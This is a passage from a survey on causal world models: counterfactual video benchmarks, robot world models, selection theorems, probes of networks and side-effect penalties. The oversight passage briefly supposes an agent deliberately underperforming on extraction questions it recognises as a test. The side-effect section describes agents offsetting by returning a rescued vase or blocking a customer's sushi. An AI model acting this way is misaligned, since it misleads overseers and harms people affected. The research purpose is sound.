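Ness and colleagues also fine-tuned an image generator on single frames from such pairs. They added a penalty that pushed the two images in a pair to share the same underlying noise, which cut the mismatch in noise from 0.79 to 0.09. But the similarity of the generated alternatives to the game's true ones fell from 0.36 to 0.20, where 1 means identical. So far, the game has been more useful for testing models than for training them.

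### Prompts that differ in one detail

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested nine video models in *What-If World*. They took frames from real driving and robot-arm recordings, just before an action began, and wrote 319 pairs of prompts that differ in one physical detail. In one pair, the car makes either "a gentle, slow-speed crawl forward" or "a maximum-effort rapid launch forward". The prompts do not reveal the outcome.

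Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked four things about each pair of videos:

- The two actions visibly differ in the way the prompts describe.
- The videos match until the change and diverge plausibly after it.
- The background is the same in both.
- The final states differ as physics predicts.

The judge agreed with human raters 82% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 84% of the time. The paired score below is the average pass rate on these four checks, and the last column gives the rate for the fourth check alone. The single-video score is the average for following the prompt, obeying physics and keeping the scene stable.

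| | Single-video score | Paired score | Correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Four open models (average) | 45.7% | 27.8% | 13.5% |

A model that returned the same video before and after the change would presumably get a paired score of 25%, because it would pass the background check and fail the other three. The open models' 28% is barely better than that.

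Cai and colleagues argue that paired scores are lower than single-video scores because models can make two convincing videos without making them differ correctly. Part of the gap arises simply because both videos in a pair have to be good. Grok Imagine carried out the requested action in 69% of single videos. If its failures were independent, it would succeed in both videos of a pair 48% of the time, and it passed the paired check 49% of the time. Other drops are too large to explain this way. HunyuanVideo-1.5 obeyed physics in 64% of single videos, so with independent failures it would pass the paired physics check 41% of the time, but it passed only 12% of the time.

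Most of the generated pairs with the wrong outcome contained at least one video with a fault of its own. Of about 2,900 pairs, 314 passed every single-video check, and only 8% of those had the wrong outcome. These few failures are still the most dangerous for a planner, because neither video shows any sign of a problem.

The models did best when the change was easy to see. Across the nine models, the outcomes differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that changed force or speed, but in only 14.2% of those that changed surface friction and 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass. A light cup and a heavy block can look alike in the first frame, so the model has to take the weight from the prompt and work out its effect. The judge may also have missed some small differences, which would exaggerate this pattern. Timing was also difficult, and the best model was right 25.6% of the time when the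 prompts differed only in the timing of an event, such as whether the car sped up before or after the one in front.

These scores date from May 2026, and developers have released newer models since. *PhyCoVE* (2026), a later benchmark for editing videos of physical events, already includes Seedance 2.5.

### Changing the scene

Real footage shows only one of the two futures, so Cai and colleagues had to rely on a judge's sense of what should have happened in the other. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated both. They built 50 scenes in the 3D graphics program Blender, each with a chain of events such as falling dominoes. They then deleted, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and reran the simulation.

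The CausalCascade benchmark compares where things move in the simulated pair with where they move in the generated pair. The "effect" score measures how well the model reproduces movement that the change added or removed. The "preserve" score does the same for movement that the change should not affect. Both scores measure overlap between regions of movement, and 1 is a perfect match.

On 225 pairs, all nine open models had low effect scores for every type of change, and the best preserve scores were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical after a change that should have mattered, and others differed in the wrong way.

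The models could rarely generate the original chain of events either, so these scores don't only measure how they respond to changes. In the unaltered scenes, overlap with the simulated movement averaged 0.19, and only 0.04 when the movement also had to happen at the right time. Li and colleagues looked for the first error in each of 90 videos, and in 84% of them it was a basic one, such as an object changing or an event never happening. Such errors make it hard to test whether a model can predict what happens when a domino is removed.

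In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) mainly test changes that should not affect the physics, though they include some that should. They rendered objects falling, colliding and passing behind one another, then varied the camera angle, the setting, the type of object and its colour. The best open model, MiniMax-H3, produced an acceptable video 36% of the time. Recolouring an object usually did little harm, but moving the camera substantially changed the quality of every model's videos, even though the event was the same. Larger models did not always do better. Given a short opening clip, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the 2-billion-parameter version.

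Begiristain and colleagues measure whether the quality of a model's videos stays the same across versions of a scene. A model whose videos were equally bad in every version would count as consistent, so the benchmark can show that a model relies on appearances but not that it predicts the right effects.

### Is a prompt an action?

Changing a prompt is an imperfect substitute for taking an action. A model trained on captioned footage learns which videos go with which captions, and a clip captioned "the car brakes hard" usually shows a reason for braking. If the model responds to that prompt by adding a pedestrian to the road, it may be making a good observational prediction and a bad interventional one. Starting the videos from the same frame reduces this problem but does not remove it. A model can also fail because it misinterprets the word "gently", even if it can predict how cars brake.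 Changing an object's mass in a simulator is a true intervention, but a robot could seldom carry it out.

A robot's planner needs to know what follows from a motor command. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested robot world models on actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. Some models received motor commands and others received written descriptions. Across 12 open and closed configurations, the models often showed the robot succeeding anyway, and larger models were not reliably better at following actions. How often this happens is unclear, because the paper's pilot study gives one model's rate as 62% in the text and 36% in a table.

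*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more carefully by executing the altered actions to confirm which ones failed. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, a released robot model gave 79% of the failing action sequences a value above 0.5, the cut-off for predicting success. When one successful and one failing sequence were picked at random, the model gave the successful one the higher value only half the time, no better than guessing.

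This can happen without a hidden confounder, because robot recordings consist mostly of successes and a model can predict the result from the scene while making little use of the action. To correct this, Xu and colleagues take a successful demonstration, alter the action partway through, run the altered version and train the model on what happens. After this training, the share of failing sequences rated as successes fell to 38%, averaged over four training runs. In the main run, the model ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time.

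The source of the failures mattered more than their number. With equal numbers of failures per task, the gap between the average values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations and 0.014 after training on failures from the robot's own fresh attempts. Each fresh attempt has its own starting situation, which the model can use to predict the result. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so only the action can explain why it ended differently.

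The remedy has limits. In the main run, the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On LIBERO-10, a set of tasks left out of the new training, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but this figure is misleading on its own because the model also rated 99% of successes as failures. On a physical robot arm, the share of failing actions for which the model predicted something closer to success fell from 90% to 33%, but this test had only 30 pairs.

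Some developers report models that respond to actions. In *EA-WM* (2026), giving the model the instruction and arm trajectory from another task changed the arm's motion but kept the starting scene. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that most of its generated videos clearly distinguish failing from successful actions. Both reports rely on selected examples, and EA-WM's example shows that the model responds but not that its response is correct.

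### When nobody recorded the actions

Most video on the internet has no record of what the person or robot was trying to do. A latent action model tries to infer the actions from the video itself, using two networks trained together. The first looks at two consecutive frames and compresses the difference between them into a short code, z, called the latent action. The second tries to reconstruct the next frame from the current frame and z:

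z = inverse(current frame, next frame)

predicted next frame = forward(current frame, z)

Training minimises the squared error of the prediction. If a robot arm moves against a still background, z only has to encode the arm's movement. Developers can then train a policy to predict z from the current frame and use a small set of labelled recordings to translate z into motor commands.

Now suppose a lorry drives past behind the arm. The second network doesn't receive the next frame, so z is its only source of information about anything that the current frame doesn't predict. Suppose also that the arm's movement accounts for 100 units of squared error and the lorry's for 1,000, and that z can encode only one of them. Encoding the lorry's movement leaves an error of 100, compared with 1,000 for the arm's, so training favours the lorry. A planner that chose z as its action would then in effect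 be choosing how the lorry moves.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for linear models. If the background varies unpredictably in every direction the image can vary, then every model with the lowest possible error has a latent action that depends on the next frame's background. They also tested a trained model on robot video by giving the first network a current frame with one robot and a next frame with a different-looking robot making the same movement. The second network, starting from the original robot, drew something closer to the other one, so the latent action had carried over the next frame's appearance as well as the movement.

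*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested several fixes on four simulated bodies with moving backgrounds, camera shake and changing colours. One expanded the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 to make room for both the action and the distractions. Together, the fixes made the true actions about eight times easier to recover from the code, but at most doubled the resulting policy's score, because the policy now had to imitate the distractions too.

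Adding a few action labels during this training helped much more. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, the policy averaged 44% of the score of an imitator trained on the fully labelled dataset. The labels helped less when the unlabelled video showed different bodies from the one being controlled, and the policy then did no better than an imitator trained on the labelled recordings alone.

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels at this stage. Its method, MaskLAM, outlines the robot in each frame and counts prediction errors only inside the outline, so describing the lorry no longer reduces the error. The researchers compared MaskLAM with LAPO, a standard latent action model, and with Nikulin and colleagues' method. Scores are percentages of the expert's score.

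| | Control Suite, plain | Control Suite, distractors | Meta-World, plain | Meta-World, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
| MaskLAM, exact outlines | 51% | 38% | 83% | 84% |
| Nikulin and colleagues' method, with labels | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |

The outlines removed the damage on Meta-World, where only the background moves. They worked less well on the Control Suite, where the camera also moves and the body itself changes colour, so some of the distraction falls inside the outline. Both remedies add information about which changes belong to the agent, which the pixels don't contain. Even perfect action labels would leave any confounding by the behaviour policy in place.

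### Running the same moment twice

A simulator can show directly which changes an action caused. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the simulator's complete state and run it forward under an action a, then restore the state and run it again under a reference action a₀, usually doing nothing. Both runs use the same random noise, so any difference between them is the effect of choosing a instead of a₀.

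Their world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict a compressed numerical description of the next frame instead of its pixels. If z(a) is now the description after action a, the effect is

Δz = z(a) − z(a₀).

Do-JEPA adds a penalty for the squared difference between the true and predicted Δz. A background that affects both descriptions equally cancels out.

Resani and Shi tested a model on an artificial system in which four objects affected one another and three irrelevant variables were strongly correlated with the action during training. The model had to choose one variable for the action to act on first. Without further guidance, it chose an irrelevant variable in every test case. When they trained it on which variable changed first between paired runs, it chose correctly 99.95% of the time. Prediction error would not have exposed the problem, because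 the model with the lowest error had no representation of where the action entered the system.

They also fine-tuned LeWM, an existing JEPA, on 10,000 pairs from a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The control model trained on the same runs without comparing them. Do-JEPA's error in predicting Δz was 28.4% lower than the control's. Its error in predicting the block's physical movement fell by 13.5% when training and testing used natural sequences of expert actions, but in another test with unfamiliar actions, it rose by 3% in the cases where the block moved.

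Training on differences can make a model worse at predicting what will happen. Suppose a block would end up at position 10 after a push and at 8 without one. A model that predicts 15 and 13 gets the effect of the push right but both positions wrong. In a second environment, CausalWorld, models trained from scratch with the new penalty had about 20% lower effect error when the block's mass and friction changed, but their error in predicting the outcome was 51–53% higher. Adding the penalty only while fine-tuning an already trained model avoided this increase and still reduced effect error by 8–13%. A planner can compare two pushes using mainly the difference, but an overseer needs the position to tell whether the arm will hit someone.

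*Twin Rollouts* (2026) extends the idea to interactive video models. It generates two futures with the same random noise and rewards the model when the futures differ correctly and only where the action should matter. It too relies on a simulator to determine what the action should affect.

Nobody can restore the real world to a saved state. A robot can repeat a trial, but a cup will be in a slightly different place, and the noise in the robot's motors and sensors will differ. Resani and Shi warn that differences between real trials are noisy and may be biased. Xu and colleagues' results with physical robots suggest that a model can still learn a good deal from approximate repeats. However, every failure in such a dataset has to actually happen, so this approach is acceptable for studying dropped cups but not car crashes.

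## Must a capable agent have a causal model, and is one found inside networks?

Tests can show that a particular network gets an effect wrong, but not whether an agent could become very capable without learning what causes what. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, does not rule this out, although people often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, under the theorem a fixed rule for choosing actions qualifies as a model, even if the rule picks the same action in every state.

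Since 2024, several papers have proved results closer to the popular version of the claim. Each shows that if an agent performs well on many tasks, its choices alone contain enough information to rebuild a model of its environment.

### Reading an arrow from a bet

Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of the world. The world changes, someone tells the agent how, and the agent decides again without retraining. If its regret stays low under a large enough set of changes, an outsider can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and when regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows linearly with it.

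Suppose two fair coins, X and Y, agree 90% of the time because one influences the other. As with the barometer, records of past tosses can't show which coin influences the other. If the agent can choose between a sure 0.7 and a bet that pays 1 if the coins match, it should take the bet.

Now someone announces that a separate coin toss will set X. If X influences Y, then Y follows the new value and the bet is still worth 0.9. If Y influences X, the announcement means that this influence has been cut, so the coins will match only half the time and the bet is worth 0.5. A low-regret agent keeps betting in the first case and takes the sure payment in the second, so its choice reveals the arrow. (If a third variable drove both coins, the agent would also stop betting when someone randomised Y instead.)

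The experimenter can also work out probabilities from the agent's choices. Let X influence Y, and let p be the unknown chance that they match after X is randomised. The experimenter announces that X will be randomised with probability q, and that otherwise the coins will be forced to disagree. The bet is then worth qp, so the best agent switches to the sure payment when qp falls to 0.7. If it switches at q = 0.78, then p = 0.7/0.78, or about 0.9.

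An imperfect agent makes this estimate less precise. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between qp = 0.65 and qp = 0.75, and the estimate of p could be anything from 0.84 to 0.97. Halving the regret roughly halves this range. At a regret of 0.2, the agent could make the same choice whichever way the causal arrow pointed, and the method would fail. As regret grows, the method misses weak influences first, because ignoring them adds little to the agent's regret.

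The full proof repeats this procedure along chains of causes. It starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works backwards, choosing the mixtures so that each switching point depends on only one unknown probability. The proof works for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

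The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. An agent trained only on the original tosses cannot know whether to keep betting after X is randomised, and either choice leaves it 0.2 worse off in one of the two possible worlds. Richens and Everitt accept that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, so no agent can be robust in this sense. A trained agent may therefore lack both the ability to handle every such change and the causal knowledge that this ability requires.

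### How much the theorem assumes

In the coin example, the agent's bet has no effect on the coins. The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, so it covers tasks like classifying an image or predicting a patient's risk, but not driving a car. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could be extended to agents that act on their environment.

The changes must also be local, meaning that each one alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. Examples include fixing its value, moving an object a set distance, or swapping heads and tails. This rules out changes like "make Y depend on X", which wouldn't make sense if Y already influenced X. The procedure can't assume the direction of influence, because that is what it is meant to discover. The agent must still do well under an enormous set of changes, which includes every random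 mixture of local changes to every variable upstream of the payoff, even variables the agent can't observe.

The best decision must also vary across possible worlds. Otherwise, an agent could always make the best decision without knowing anything about the world.

Finally, the agent is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment, and who must judge the patients' risks without trial and error. To do this well for any treatment, the doctor needs to know how the relevant diseases, symptoms and side effects influence one another. A doctor who could experiment in the new ward might do well without knowing any of this beforehand.

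*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem assumes they learn of changes through a channel outside the world being modelled. One of the paper's authors agreed in the post's comments that this was unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model.

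The reply is correct, but it applies only to agents that succeed at the harder task. An agent that can see neither coin and isn't told that X has been randomised can't respond to the change, however much it knows about coins, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The assumption that the agent can find out about the change is more natural for language models, since a user can describe the change in the prompt.

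### When the agent's actions have effects

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that affect their environment. One example is a sprinkler controller that is rewarded if the grass is wet but penalized for using water. Its decision affects the payoff partly by changing whether the grass is wet, which the original theorem doesn't allow.

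Their worked example shows how to get around this. The agent picks 0 or 1 and earns 1 if its choice matches a variable A. Its choice also affects another variable, B, and the question is whether B affects A. The experimenter first fixes B at 0, which stops the agent's choice from influencing A through B. The agent is now simply betting on A, and it chooses 0 because A is then 0 in 70% of cases, a figure the experimenter doesn't know yet.

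To find the probability that A is 0 when B is fixed at 0, the experimenter asks the agent to bet on A's value. The experimenter announces that B will be fixed at 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be forced to 1. If the probability being sought is 0.7, betting on 0 wins with probability 0.7q and betting on 1 wins with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so the experimenter can calculate the 0.7 from the value of q at which the agent switches its bet. A similar procedure with B fixed at 1 gives a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, B affects A.

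This extension needs strong assumptions of its own. The agent must be optimal, not just good. The experimenter must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and all the probabilities involved. For the sprinkler, that means knowing how likely the grass is to get wet with and without the sprinkler, in rain and in dry weather. The main thing left to learn is how likely rain is in each month. An overseer would usually most want to know what the agent's actions do, but the procedure assumes much of that is already known.

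An agent's behaviour is more informative when the agent makes a sequence of decisions. The experimenter then needs to know only a decision's immediate effects within the same time step, and can recover its effects on the next step from the agent's behaviour. Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model of an environment it shares with other agents, and that the experimenter can then use the model to work out the best policies for those other agents.

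The NeurIPS version, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), again uses optimal policies to extract the model. The workshop paper described the case of good but not optimal policies as work in progress.

### Many goals in one environment

An agent can also be general by pursuing many goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and colleagues study agents that observe the whole state of such an environment and can be given multi-step goals, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report that it is broken". They assume the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. They show how to extract the environment's transition probabilities, the chance of each next state after each action in each state.

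The method again uses either-or choices. To find out how often a robot's grip succeeds, we give it the goal of either pressing a green button and then succeeding in at most k of 100 attempts, or pressing a red button and then succeeding in more than k. It must choose a button before the first attempt. If its grip works 80% of the time, a robot that chooses optimally presses red for every k below 80 and green from 80 upwards. We can therefore read off the success rate from which button it presses for each k, without watching it grip anything.

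If P is the true probability of a transition and n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and a failure rate of 10%, this is about 0.06. Longer goals can make up for frequent failure, so an agent that fails 90% of the time would reveal just as much if it could handle goals about nine times as long.

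The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. With the same n and δ, it allows an error of 0.005 for a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts, which is five times the transition's probability. A capable agent may therefore have a very inaccurate model of rare accidents, which overseers often most need it to predict.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

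An agent that cares only about the next state can perform well without a detailed world model. It needs to know which action is most likely to reach its goal immediately, but not how likely. It would make the same choice between two actions if their chances of success were 90% and 80% as if they were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues construct a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that value can't be inferred from the agent's behaviour. A short-sighted agent might still have a detailed model, but good performance doesn't prove that it does.

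Even perfect transition probabilities can leave causal questions unanswered. Suppose pressing a button tosses coins X and Y from the earlier example. The transition table then gives two heads a probability of 45%, two tails 45%, and each mismatch 5%, whichever coin influences the other. An agent can use this table to pursue any goal, such as getting two heads three times in a row, without knowing what would happen if someone turned X over. If one of the agent's own actions turned X over, the table would have to include the result.

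Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent may therefore excel at everything its users ask and still respond badly when someone else changes the environment in a way the agent itself could not.

### Randomness, averages and memory

Results of this kind are called selection theorems because they show what structure an agent selected for good performance must have. The 2026 theorems mostly relax the assumptions about the agent.

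The 2025 theorem assumed an agent that never randomises its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, provided the failure rate is below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent that knows nothing can press red or green at random and still achieve at least half the best possible success rate on the either-or goals. Below the limit, an agent that randomises must still learn its environment, but the model extracted from it is less precise. For the gripping robot, with sequences of 201 sub-goals and a failure rate of 10%, the error bound rises from about 0.04 to about 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need only be competent at a much smaller set of goals, each combining just two sequences.

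Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of good performance on every goal with good average performance. The argument treats prediction as a series of bets on whether an event will happen. If the event's probability is m away from one half, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

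For an event with an 80% chance, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent whose regret on such bets is at most 3% must therefore choose the better side at least 96% of the time. For an event with a 51% chance, even always choosing the worse side gives a regret below 4%, so the agent's choice is weak evidence of what it knows.

The same argument shows when an agent needs memory. A robot might be in a corridor that looks identical on two floors, where the next door leads to a charger 80% of the time on one floor and 20% on the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the floors, it must bet the same way on both, and its average regret will be at least 37.5% if it visits them equally often. A robot with low regret must therefore have memory that distinguishes them. Simple bets don't reveal the exact probabilities, though, since a good agent bets the same way at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi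 recovers the probabilities by offering alternatives with different known chances of winning, similar to the sure 0.7 in the coin example.

These theorems recover predictions given an action. To call the predictions interventional, Nayebi has to assume that an agent choosing an action is equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to someone setting it from outside. This assumption is reasonable if the state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. It would fail in the clinic example if the state left out the patients' hypertension. The theorems show that an agent needs accurate predictions about its own actions, but they assume those predictions are causal, so they don't turn an observational model into a causal one.

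No pattern of success at ordinary goals can settle counterfactual questions, meaning questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two machines each have buttons 0 and 1 and a light that comes on half the time whichever button is pressed. In the first machine, a hidden coin flip alone controls the light. In the second, the coin flip decides what the light does under button 0, and button 1 reverses that result. An agent could predict the odds perfectly for both machines. But if it pressed 0 and the light came on, pressing 1 instead would also have lit it in the first machine and would not have in the second.

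### Does recoverable mean stored?

The *Illustrated Summary* argues that the phrase "world model" in the title of Richens and Everitt's paper is misleading. The phrase suggests to most readers that the agent's mind contains a representation of the world that the agent consults. The paper's theorems show only that an outsider can compute a model from the agent's behaviour. The post compares this with a classic theorem in economics, which derives a utility function from a person's choices without showing that the person's mind contains one.

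The recovered model also depends on which variables the questioner chooses. In the post's hypothetical example, someone questions a language model about health by telling it that a person's diet has changed and seeing what it recommends. Variables like sodium intake and arterial stiffness would produce one causal graph, while broader ones like dietary habits and life expectancy would produce another. Both graphs would describe the system's implied beliefs, but they can't both be a literal copy of its internal model.

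Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, an agent could be a huge table listing the best choice for every possible change. An outsider could work out the direction of the arrow between the coins from that table, even though no single entry records it.

No real network could store such a table, because the possible mixtures of changes are endless. A network of limited size that handled all of them would probably have to compute its choices from something like the causal structure. This efficiency argument is plausible but isn't part of the proofs, and it weakens as the agent can handle fewer changes.

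Real agents handle far fewer changes than the theorem needs. The CoinRun agents failed when researchers moved the coin, a single local change. Small language models trained on interventions still followed misleading correlations when both kinds of evidence were in their context. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes would reveal part of the causal model. This fits the coin example, where we can infer whether X influences Y from good choices after X is randomised, but can infer nothing about other variables. So we can't use the theorem to infer a full causal model from a system's general ability. Someone would have to list the changes the system copes with and work out what causal knowledge those require.

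Failure doesn't prove ignorance either, because an agent could know the right probabilities and plan badly. Richens and colleagues note that their method may then underestimate what the agent knows. They also describe a variant for agents with mistaken beliefs. If an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model instead of the true one.

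For some kinds of oversight, it doesn't matter whether the model is stored or only implied. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from a capable agent and using it to check whether plans are safe, in areas where people have no good model of their own. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it works even if the developer keeps the network's weights private. But it assumes that the agent does as well on the questions used to extract the model as it does on real tasks. If the agent recognised the questions as a test and answered some of them badly on purpose, the extracted model would be wrong, and the procedure wouldn't reveal it. An overseer who wants to check for this has a reason to look inside the network.

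### What researchers find inside

The best-known evidence comes from a small GPT-style network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. They looked for the state of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some fact about the world from the activations. Li and colleagues found the board state there, and in 2023 Neel Nanda found that the network represents it linearly.

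A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to change the board they represented. The network's predictions changed to match the new board, even when that board was unlike any position in the training data. Richens and Everitt take this as a sign that the network uses a representation of the process behind its data "much like a causal model".

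The experiment supports the causal claim that changing the network's internal board changes its predictions. It doesn't show that the network distinguishes observing from intervening in the world it models. Othello is a poor test of this because the sequence of moves completely determines the board. The pieces end up in the same places whether a player chose a move for some hidden reason or somebody else picked it at random. A network that had never learned the difference between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) would therefore predict the legal moves just as well.

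Richens and colleagues raise two further doubts. A representation of the current board is less than a world model in their sense, which must also predict how each action changes the state. And because people train the probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe, or partly in each. Editing the activations helps with the second problem, but they warn that it risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent's behaviour to adapt sensibly to an edited world state is close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The warning seems fair when researchers assume that the behaviour will adapt, but it has less force when they test whether it does, as in the Othello experiment, where the predictions could have stayed the same or become nonsense.

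Butkus and Kriegeskorte offer more relevant evidence from a transformer they trained on an invented language. When they overwrote a causal arrow encoded in its activations, its predictions about interventions changed. But this was a toy system, and its training text labelled interventions as such.

Researchers could use the clinic example to run a similar test on a more realistic network. They would train it on records in which physicians gave a drug mainly to patients who were likely to live, together with enough experimental data to settle the drug's true effect. They would then find the activations that represent the physicians' prescribing rule and edit them so that the drug appears to have been given at random. The network's estimate of survival among patients who *took* the drug should fall from 74% to 25%. Its estimate of survival if everyone *were given* the drug should stay at 25%,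 because the prescribing rule does not affect it. If both estimates changed, the network would be using the prescribing rule to predict the drug's effect, even if all its answers had been correct before the edit.

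## How does a side-effect penalty depend on the agent's causal model?

An agent with a good causal model can work out which changes in its surroundings it caused. This matters when the reward function covers only the task, as when a robot earns reward for carrying a box across a room and loses none for breaking a vase on the way. A side effect is a difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. The agent can observe only what happened and has to estimate the alternative. Every side-effect penalty therefore depends on an interventional or counterfactual prediction, and an error in that prediction becomes an error in the penalty.

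Most proposals have the same form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by the options the agent has lost:

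d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x of the environment. R(s; x), the reachability of x from s, is the expected value of γᴺ on the best route, where N is the number of steps to x and γ is a discount of 1 or slightly less. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

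Suppose the only things that can change in a room are two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four states. With γ = 1, an agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach two of the four states, and d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and d is 0.75. A cruder measure, which only checks whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

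### Compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on two small grid worlds with conveyor belts. In the first, the belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal square. In the second, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The table shows what agents did under relative reachability with γ = 0.99.

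| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | A world in which the agent never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | A world in which the agent skipped only its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

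Under the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized when the customer eats the sushi, because it can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. It therefore avoids the penalty by keeping the dish from the customer. This baseline requires only a record of the starting state, not a causal model, so it can't separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, rejects it because it gives an agent a reason to force the world back to its initial state.

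The inaction baseline handles the sushi correctly, because the customer would also have eaten it if the agent had never moved. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so rescuing it counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then returns the vase to the belt, a behaviour known as offsetting. The formula penalises only lost options, and a rescued vase can still be broken later. However, the states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away, so discounting makes them slightly less reachable, which incurs a penalty. With no discounting (γ = 1), this penalty vanished and the agent left the rescued vase where it was.

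*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent receives any penalty for saving the vase in the same step as the reward, and from then on the baseline includes the safe vase.

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects, however. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, one step later the vase is going to break whatever the agent does. The usual remedy is to run both branches forward in a model, with the agent idle in each, and compare the results. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case this does not fix. An agent on its way to a shop opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The forward run penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the simulated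 agent then stands idle. The real agent could close the door, but that would not reduce its penalty, because the penalty has already been applied and the vase now breaks by default.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to the inaction baseline, which brings back offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that neither baseline is good enough, because an agent should close the door but should not put the vase back on the belt. They suggest using a causal graph to distinguish these cases. The unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the task, so the agent should leave it alone, whereas opening the door was only a step towards completing it. The agent's causal model must then identify what the completed task causes, as well as what would happen without the agent. It remains an open question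 how to extend this solution to tasks with no single goal state.

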